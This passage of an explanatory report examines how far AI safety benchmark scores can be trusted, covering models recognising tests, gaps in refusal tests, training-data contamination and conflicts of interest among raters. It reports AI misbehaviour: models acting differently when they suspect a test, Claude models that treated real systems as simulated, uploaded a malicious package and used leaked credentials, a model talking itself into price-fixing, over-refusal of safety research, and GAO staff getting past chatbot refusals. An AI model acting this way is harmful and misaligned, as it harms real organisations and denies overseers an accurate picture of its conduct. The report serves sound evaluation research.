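A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read records of AI conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

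The researchers measured how well each model recognizes tests by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, but that study used different records and questions.

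These figures come from asking the models directly, so they are weak evidence of how often a model notices a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. In tests for scheming by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was much lower in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark covering chat and robot control. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of chat episodes and 6% of robot episodes, and most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All these counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

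DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that suspected a test half the time would have a measured rate of 31.5% but act unsafely 39% of the time in real use. The cause is uncertain, though, because the most blatantly dangerous tasks may be the easiest both to recognize as tests and to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then did what the operator had asked.

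Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of whether that awareness affects its behavior. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was in a test, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding thoughts about testing to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions.

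*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues finding that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

Most of these experiments looked for misbehavior such as deception, so the effect of test recognition on refusal scores is less clear. Test recognition would change a ranking only if it helped some models more than others. That is plausible, since newer models are better at recognizing tests, but the studies here don't show it happening on a leaderboard. Li and colleagues also point out that recognizing a test can make a model behave worse, because the model may act as if its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

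### Dangers that refusal tests miss

A model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

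Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

A test of refusals wouldn't have revealed this, because the models' assignment to break into a practice machine was legitimate and they had no reason to refuse it. The harm came from how they pursued it. Even Anthropic's pre-release audits, which go well beyond counting refusals, hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

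Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models look safer on this test, but they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for the real world.

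There are reasons to be careful about drawing broad conclusions from the incidents. The models ran without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's released models, and the company found that one set of its filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

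A milder case involves Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's testers couldn't reliably get past its safeguards, but in a simulated business the model persuaded itself to fix prices, which it had earlier called unethical. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

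Safety benchmarks often have gaps in coverage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their creators had already identified. Only two were designed to be able to uncover entirely unforeseen risks. Of the 210, 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

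Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

adjusted failure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, using a collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The last column here follows from that formula and the paper's inputs. For violence and sexual content, the paper prints different figures, which don't match its formula.

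| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The failure rate on sexual content is about seven times that on self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about 800 times as high. One bad answer about self-harm may still do far more damage than many explicit stories, so a buyer would also need to consider severity to judge which problem is worse. An ordinary refusal score includes neither severity nor frequency.

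Single-turn tests also miss what happens after the first refusal. In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks on people or the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Yet each platform later gave information that GAO judged, from research, surveillance and interviews with experts, to be viable for planning an attack.

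Getting past each chatbot's refusals took less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. An evaluator who stopped at the first refusal could have passed all four chatbots. The published results cover only one kind of attack per platform, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates or rank the chatbots.

### What the scores are still good for

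A bad score is usually more informative than a good one. A model that helps with a plainly harmful request is easy to misuse, whatever the test leaves out. In March 2026, ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on a test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. Perplexity assisted would-be attackers in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged them in 76%. GAO got harmful information from Claude too, but someone planning an attack would have had much less trouble getting help from Perplexity or Meta AI. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin for what it doesn't cover.

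Refusal scores also help predict behavior in some other settings. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and scores on a separate jailbreak test. Models that resist jailbreaks in chat therefore tend to complete less of a harmful task as agents. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97, because it comes from only 19 models. It also covers only harmful assignments, whereas Anthropic's incidents arose from legitimate ones.

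Composite scores that penalize over-refusal can stop a model from winning by refusing everything, but only if the formula is right. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that were justified. A model that refuses everything gets

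F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

where h is the share of test requests that are harmful. If half are harmful, it gets 0.67 out of 1, and if nine out of ten are, it gets 0.95.

R-Judge also uses F1 to score models' verdicts on whether an agent behaved safely. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69, above five of the 21 real models, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A poor F1 score can therefore reflect the formula more than the model's ability. Averaging a model's accuracy on harmful items with its accuracy on harmless ones avoids this problem, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

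People who build safety benchmarks don't necessarily rely on them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those in industry based their safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. One worried that benchmarks could give companies "a false sense" of safety, but also thought they could help hold companies accountable, as long as those companies didn't influence the tests.

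## What happens to a safety score when the test questions are in the training data?

A model that has trained on a test's questions may get a higher score without doing any better on questions it hasn't seen. Researchers have documented this on capability benchmarks. They have also found many safety test items in public training data, but few have measured how this affects scores. The most detailed measurement, on a safety filter, showed little effect. Safety scores are also harder to interpret than capability scores, because developers have good reasons to train a model on harmful requests like those in the tests.

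### How test questions reach training data

Much contamination is accidental. Developers collect training text from the web, where most benchmark authors publish their questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chatbots, calls this the most common route. Excluding the original page doesn't solve the problem, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Users also paste test questions into chatbots, and developers may later train on those conversations.

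Evaluators can leak questions too. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, they have to send the developer every question, and the developer may log it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where students can remember and pass on only a little of what they saw. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions. Developers can promise not to log tests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a "double-blind" method, piloted by Google, that hides the questions from the developer.

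Developers also generate artificial training data modeled on a benchmark. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes how its team did this for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The team wrote 33 sample instructions covering IFEval's 25 types of constraint and had GPT-4o produce new ones, which gave them 29,980 training examples. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice with the test's format even if it never sees a test question.

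Finally, a developer can train on the test deliberately. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because a question added on purpose looks the same in the data as one from a web crawl.

### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. The Tulu team looked for sequences of eight tokens that appeared in both a test question and a training example. They counted a question as overlapping if matches with a single training example covered more than half of the question. This catches a math problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it can miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, but couldn't reliably tell paraphrases from different questions on the same subject.

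Text searches also miss translations. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small model that labels Russian and English messages as safe or unsafe. Its developers found 27.1% of a Russian test set in their training data but only 0.07% of the English version, even though the English questions are translations of the same material. Searches can also miss reworded questions, even when training on them greatly improves a model's score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

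Benchmark authors can make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for and use to exclude the files from training. The string doesn't help if developers ignore it or if someone copies the questions into a forum post without it.

People without access to the training data can compare a model's scores on original and reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to reword the questions without changing what they test, then publishing both scores with margins of error. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't prove contamination, because the new wording may be harder or the model may have learned the test's usual format without seeing the questions.

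A small gap between a model's scores on original and altered questions can suggest that it didn't rely on memorized answers. Anthropic found most of CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts, in the training data for Claude Mythos Preview. It altered 100 of the questions, and all the models it tested scored slightly higher on the altered versions, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the model's system card. The company left out its results on MMMU-Pro, another image test, because it couldn't easily make equivalent questions.

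Newly written questions are a stronger check, since not even a paraphrase of them can be in the training data. But they have to be as hard as the old ones, which takes a lot of work to ensure.

### Old and new math problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a set of grade school math problems from 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model.

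The old and new problem sets were very similar. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder. Two models that predated GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The gap appeared in nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models, but the leading models showed little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps (r² = 0.36). This suggests that some had partly memorized the test, but the correlation leaves most of the variation in the gaps unexplained. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, which the researchers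 took as a sign of gaming.

A model could memorize test problems and still be able to do math. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The leading models may have had fewer test problems in their training data, or they may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap between its scores on old and new problems, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

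### SWE-bench Verified

A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI introduced in August 2024. In each task, a model must fix a problem that programmers had already fixed in a public Python project, so the solutions were online from the start. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

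OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to each model's score.

Contamination probably helped most on badly designed tasks. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name. A model that remembered the original fix could pass such a test even though a good programmer would fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that was described in the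 project's release notes but not in the instructions.

About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. But Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in an independent test by vals.ai, according to Digital Applied (2026). If that test used all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the fixes, or it may have been better at guessing what the tests checked for.

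Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview gives some reason to think recent gains are real. The company filtered out tasks that the model seemed to have memorized, and the model kept a large lead over the other models no matter how strict the filter was. However, a filter that looks for memorized code could miss less exact knowledge, such as a setting the model remembers from release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

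SWE-bench Verified is still in use. Digital Applied counted 100 models on one public leaderboard for it on June 16, 2026. Brand and Denain, of Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high but also call it one of the best public tests of coding agents. Epoch AI was still updating its own version of the test in March 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the fix during the test. Looking up the fix would inflate the score even if the model had never seen the task in training.

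### Teaching a behavior or teaching the test

A developer has little reason to train a coding model on the exact tasks in a coding test, except to raise its score. A developer who trains on safety test questions may have another reason, because safety training routinely uses harmful requests paired with refusals, and published benchmarks are a convenient source of such requests.

The correct response to most items in a refusal test is the same: refusal. A model only has to learn what the test's requests look like to do well, not memorize hundreds of answers. Leaked questions can therefore help even if the model can't recite any of them.

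*TAP* (2026), a paper on an unusual type of language model, shows how ordinary safety training can overlap with a test. The training set included 256 requests from HarmBench, 509 from AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests) and 90 from JailbreakBench, plus about 2,000 paraphrases. The researchers reported this and tested the models on the other 144 HarmBench requests. If a leaderboard had used all 400 HarmBench requests, the models would have trained on 64% of the test.

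An evaluator should check whether the improvement also appears on unseen requests of the same kind. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark and 60% of fresh requests on the same subjects. After training, it refuses 95% of the public ones. If it also refuses 90% of the fresh ones, 30 of the 35 points have carried over, and the model has mostly learned to refuse that kind of request. If it refuses only 65% of the fresh ones, 5 points have carried over, and most of the improvement is limited to the benchmark. The evaluator also needs to check whether the model refuses harmless requests.

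It matters where the fresh requests come from. Most of the 144 test requests in *TAP* weren't close in meaning to anything in the training set, so the researchers doubt that their models memorized near copies. But they acknowledge that the models may have learned patterns specific to HarmBench. Requests from different authors would be a better check. *HARC* (2026) reports that one set of its training data shared topics with its attack tests but no exact prompts. One would expect this from normal safety training, though a search for exact prompts wouldn't find paraphrases.

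A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it, by repeatedly adjusting the model and keeping the changes that raise its score. Anthropic discusses this in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company says it uses canary strings to exclude public alignment tests from training and doesn't build close copies of its alignment tests to train on. When an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a small separate test to measure progress and trains on data that differs from both the audit and the test. For example, it found that its models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between other training datasets and corrected the imbalance without training on AI safety research data.

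A better result on those requests would be good evidence that the behavior had changed. Outsiders can't check this account, though, because the training data is private and Anthropic removed parts of the report before publishing it.

### What researchers have measured on safety benchmarks

The Tulu team searched several public datasets for items from safety tests. The table shows some of the overlaps it found:

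| Safety test | Public dataset | Share of test items found |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | WildJailbreak | 6.3% |
| HarmBench | LMSys Chat 1M | 9.4% |
| WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | 8.2% |
| JailbreakTrigger | WildGuardMix | 19.0% |
| JailbreakTrigger | LMSys Chat 1M | 75.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | 54.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | LMSys Chat 1M | 90.3% |

LMSys Chat and WildChat contain real users' conversations, and many users try jailbreaks they have found online. This probably explains the highest figures. The matching rule may also exaggerate them, since two jailbreaks can share a long introduction but contain different requests.

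These figures show that developers can easily include test items in training data by accident, but they don't measure how much this raises scores. The team left out some of these datasets and removed the overlapping examples from the ones it used. Its models' average performance fell slightly after several rounds of cleaning, but that average covers many skills besides safety.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comes closer to measuring the effect. It reports that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety test, overlapped with the training data for a safety filter, even though the filter's developers had tried to remove such overlaps. When they deleted the 199 exact matches from the test, the filter's F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. With a much stricter rule that removed 394 of the 1,964 prompts, the score fell to 0.809.

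The score changed most on S-Eval, a collection of attacks. After the developers removed a contaminated category, the share of attacks the filter caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. The filter had caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category, perhaps because its training data contained the same jailbreak wording or because those attacks were easy to spot.

These results suggest that the filter did about as well on most of the prompts it hadn't seen. They don't show how it would have scored if it hadn't trained on the leaked prompts, since that training may also have improved its answers to the rest of the test. The study also covers only one small filter, and a large chatbot may behave differently.

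Another study found much larger gaps. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Here are the results for four of them:

| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
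| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts, but on the new prompts it came fifth of the nine filters with published results. A buyer who relied on the public results would have picked a filter that missed most of the new attacks.

Young acknowledges that the drop doesn't prove contamination. Many of the new prompts hid their purpose behind a business or research setting, while the public ones were often plainly harmful. In one new prompt, a supposed vendor asked how to access a company's vendor database, which a reasonable filter might allow. The public set also contained about 500 harmless conversations, while the new set had only 10 harmless prompts. This difference could explain much of the drop for filters that let almost everything through, but it explains little of the drop for Qwen3Guard, which did about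 equally well on harmful and harmless public prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a filter called protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but caught almost none of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The two tests may measure different skills, so this is weak evidence of memorization. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the typical refusal rate was 94% on harmful requests from public safety sets and 65% on a test with reworded requests. This drop is consistent with models relying on familiar wording, whether or not they had seen the test questions.

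No study seems to have trained two otherwise identical chatbots, one with HarmBench or AdvBench items and one without, and compared them on both the public test and new requests. That experiment would show how many points come from contamination. The existing evidence suggests the effect can be close to zero but doesn't establish how large it can get.

### What a buyer sees

Contamination can make models look more alike than they are. As a simple illustration, suppose a model gets every leaked item right and does as well as usual on the rest:

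observed score = true score + leaked share × (100 − true score)

If model A's true score is 90 and model B's is 70, and both have trained on 80% of the test, they will score 98 and 94, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. If only model B has trained on those items, it will score 94 to model A's 90 and rank first. Model B will outrank model A whenever it alone has trained on more than two-thirds of the test.

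Models can also get similar scores without contamination. In the tests of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the four competing models all caught 99% of the harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. On another English set of harmful prompts, the same four caught between 62.3% and 90.9%. SimpleSafetyTests may be too easy, since all its prompts are plainly unsafe. A buyer can't tell from the scores whether a test is easy, the questions have leaked, or the models have all become safer.

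Small differences near the top of a leaderboard mean very little. On a test with 100 prompts, a single answer changes a model's score by a full point and can change its rank. A buyer could learn more by writing 50 new requests about the harms that matter most to it. If a filter caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. A test that size couldn't separate two similar products, but it could reveal a drop like Qwen3Guard's.

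## How far can buyers trust the scores that vendors report?

Few buyers have time to write their own tests, but most can read the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model and that often includes results from the developer's own tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that people commonly rely on these self-reported scores when deciding whether to adopt a model, partly because reading them takes no computing power.

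A self-reported score can mislead buyers even when it is accurate, because the developer chooses the test, runs it and decides whether to publish the result. Buyers can use outside raters instead, but several have business ties to the companies they rate.

### What a developer decides

A developer chooses which benchmark scores to publish. Suppose it runs ten benchmarks, and the model's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. If the developer publishes only the best four, they will average about 84.5, although every published number is correct.

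The vendor also chooses which version of the model to test and which safeguards to leave on. Meta's experimental Llama 4, which was tested, differed substantially from the version it released. Smaller settings can also affect scores. For example, a tight length limit can cut an answer off before it reaches the harmful part, and a grader may then mark it as safe.

The number of attempts can change the result even more, as it did in Arena's safety ranking for agents. In one contest, Gray Swan found that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. A developer with similar results from its own testers could truthfully publish either figure.

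A model's score also depends on the choice of AI judge, because some judges often decline to grade harmful answers. Kaiyom and colleagues cite work in which judges' refusal rates ranged from 2% for GPT-4o to 51.9% for a Gemini model. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are harmful and the judge declines to grade half of those 20. A developer that drops the ungraded answers will report an attack success rate of 10 out of 90, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

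Readers could allow for some of these choices if they knew about them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results.

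Developers disclosed fewer of their test settings than outsiders did. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and someone else. The outside results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' results included none. Some developers may have given these details in documents that the database doesn't draw on, but a buyer who finds only the score on a comparison site still doesn't have them.

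### How much system cards have in common

Even when the full settings are known, scores from different tests are hard to compare. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in 2024, they first checked which of 24 prominent models already had published results on its five benchmarks. They counted results from developers and from the benchmarks' creators, and marked models for which only an earlier version had a score. They concluded that prominent models lacked coverage.

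An early version of *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a survey by Röttger and colleagues, found that developers had used only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks on leading models. The updated survey covers 144 safety test datasets and the 29 model releases that accounted for the top 50 places on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Developers had used 14 of the 144 datasets, so the share fell slightly, from 12% to 10%. Six of the 14 were used in only one release.

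Thirteen of the 29 releases, including GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, came with no safety results. Eleven of the other 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed test data, and the developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 reported safety results only on such data. Private questions are useful when an outside evaluator puts the same ones to every model, but when each developer keeps its own, nobody else can run them on a rival's model.

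TruthfulQA was the most popular public benchmark, with results in eight releases. Ren and colleagues found that its scores closely track general capability, so it is a poor basis for comparing safety. Developers often presented it as a capability test.

The most recent count is in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. It looks at seven well-known models from 2025 and checks whether their developers reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities:

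| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety and related benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

A buyer could compare GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on at least seven of the capability benchmarks, but on none of the safety benchmarks. GPT-5.2's only safety score is for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that no other developer in the table reported. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, at most one, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large, shares a safety benchmark.

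According to Stanford HAI, developers run internal safety evaluations and red-teaming but rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks, so the empty cells don't mean that they skipped safety testing. They also have some good reasons to avoid the public tests. On HELM's version of HarmBench, one of the listed benchmarks, the leading models now score too closely to tell apart, and HarmBench questions have turned up in public training data. A new private test may be better evidence about one model, but buyers can't use it to compare that model with its rivals.

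*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about each test, including what it measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard initially covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons. It would make individual results easier to interpret, but two developers could both follow it and still use different tests.

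### When outsiders run the same test

The best check on a self-reported score is for someone else to run the same test on the same model. Outside tests don't always confirm what developers report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It's hard to say how often outside results differ from developers' own, because repeated tests are so rare. In the database that Reuel, Chim and colleagues built, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

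The researchers found 181 cases where more than one organization reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, or 52%, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Buyers therefore have reason to distrust small differences between models when the scores come from different sources.

The count isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores, because it covers every kind of benchmark, doesn't record whose number was higher, and can include disagreements between two outside testers. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so two careful testers could easily differ by more than 5 points. Since the settings are usually missing, readers often can't tell whether the testers ran the same test in the same way.

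The developer was the only source of results for just 0.8% of the database's pairings on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones. Buyers can therefore usually find a model's score on a public safety benchmark from someone other than the vendor.

Private tests are the bigger problem for buyers, because outsiders cannot rerun a test whose questions are secret and so cannot check the developer's score. This probably helps explain why it is hard to find a case in which an outsider got a clearly different score from the one a developer published for a named safety test.

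Outsiders also tend to explain their results in more detail. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The study covered seven social effects of AI, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the handling of sensitive content such as hate speech. They gave 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result explained in enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

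The researchers' search method probably widened the gap, because they looked for outside work that evaluated these subjects but gave a developer's report a zero for each subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, and a detailed report can still describe a bad test. But the researchers found that developers' reports became less detailed over time, which the search method doesn't explain. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

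Interviews with ten people from organizations that build models suggest why. One person at a company said such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said companies focus on toxic content because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation. If these accounts are typical, developers would publish more safety results once buyers asked for them, but they would also have more reason to choose the results that help sales.

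### Who pays the raters?

An outside rater has no model of its own to promote, but it needs income. Dave and colleagues warn that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they evaluate or sell them services. Several publishers of safety rankings have such financial ties to developers they rate.

Gray Swan publishes its hazard tracker and sells pre-release testing to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings rigorous enough to cite in a model card and a continuous supply of attacks for improving their safeguards. A customer that trains on these attacks may do better against similar ones in Gray Swan's public tests. The gain in safety could be real, but a rival that didn't pay would have had less training on such attacks.

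In early December 2026, Gray Swan added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan now rates a system that uses its own technology. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had been the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest, so a much better score for the Cygnet version would be good advertising for Gray Swan. Buyers should check whether Gray Swan's independence policy for the tracker identifies which rated developers are Gray Swan customers.

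Artificial Analysis calls itself independent but also sells to AI labs. In 2025, its subscriptions started at $3,000 a quarter, and it advertised a service for product launches that included "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company's website names eight investors but doesn't list any positions they hold at AI companies.

Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, to develop a list of the risks that models pose to businesses for its Safety Index. Other developers, including AI21 and Naver, supported the work. The partners also include Scale, which runs a leaderboard for one of the index's five tests, and security companies such as Gray Swan. The index starts with harms that these partners considered most concerning. A developer could benefit without influencing any scores if the index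 happened to cover the harms its models handle best.

MLCommons is an industry association, so companies with products to grade can help shape its standards. Its private questions, secret judges and threat of a permanent ban protect against developers who try to game the test, but not against conflicts of interest among the people who write it.

The sponsors of RiskRubric have a different incentive. Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma, which produce the ratings with the Cloud Security Alliance, are AI security companies. They could profit from grades that are too harsh, because a poor grade gives buyers a reason to buy protection. The Cloud Security Alliance presents the partnership as a reason to trust the leaderboard, but its overview doesn't discuss what the partners sell.

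Nobody seems to have shown that any of these ties between raters and developers changed a model's score. Raters would also find it very difficult to do without them. Thorough testing is expensive, and only the developer can provide a model before its release or a version with the safeguards removed. A rater that refused all contact with developers could test only publicly available models, after buyers had already started choosing.

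The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, tried to set limits on these ties in 2025. Dave and colleagues describe its standard, AEF-1, as a set of minimum conditions that cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. SecureBio, a member that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published how it applies them:

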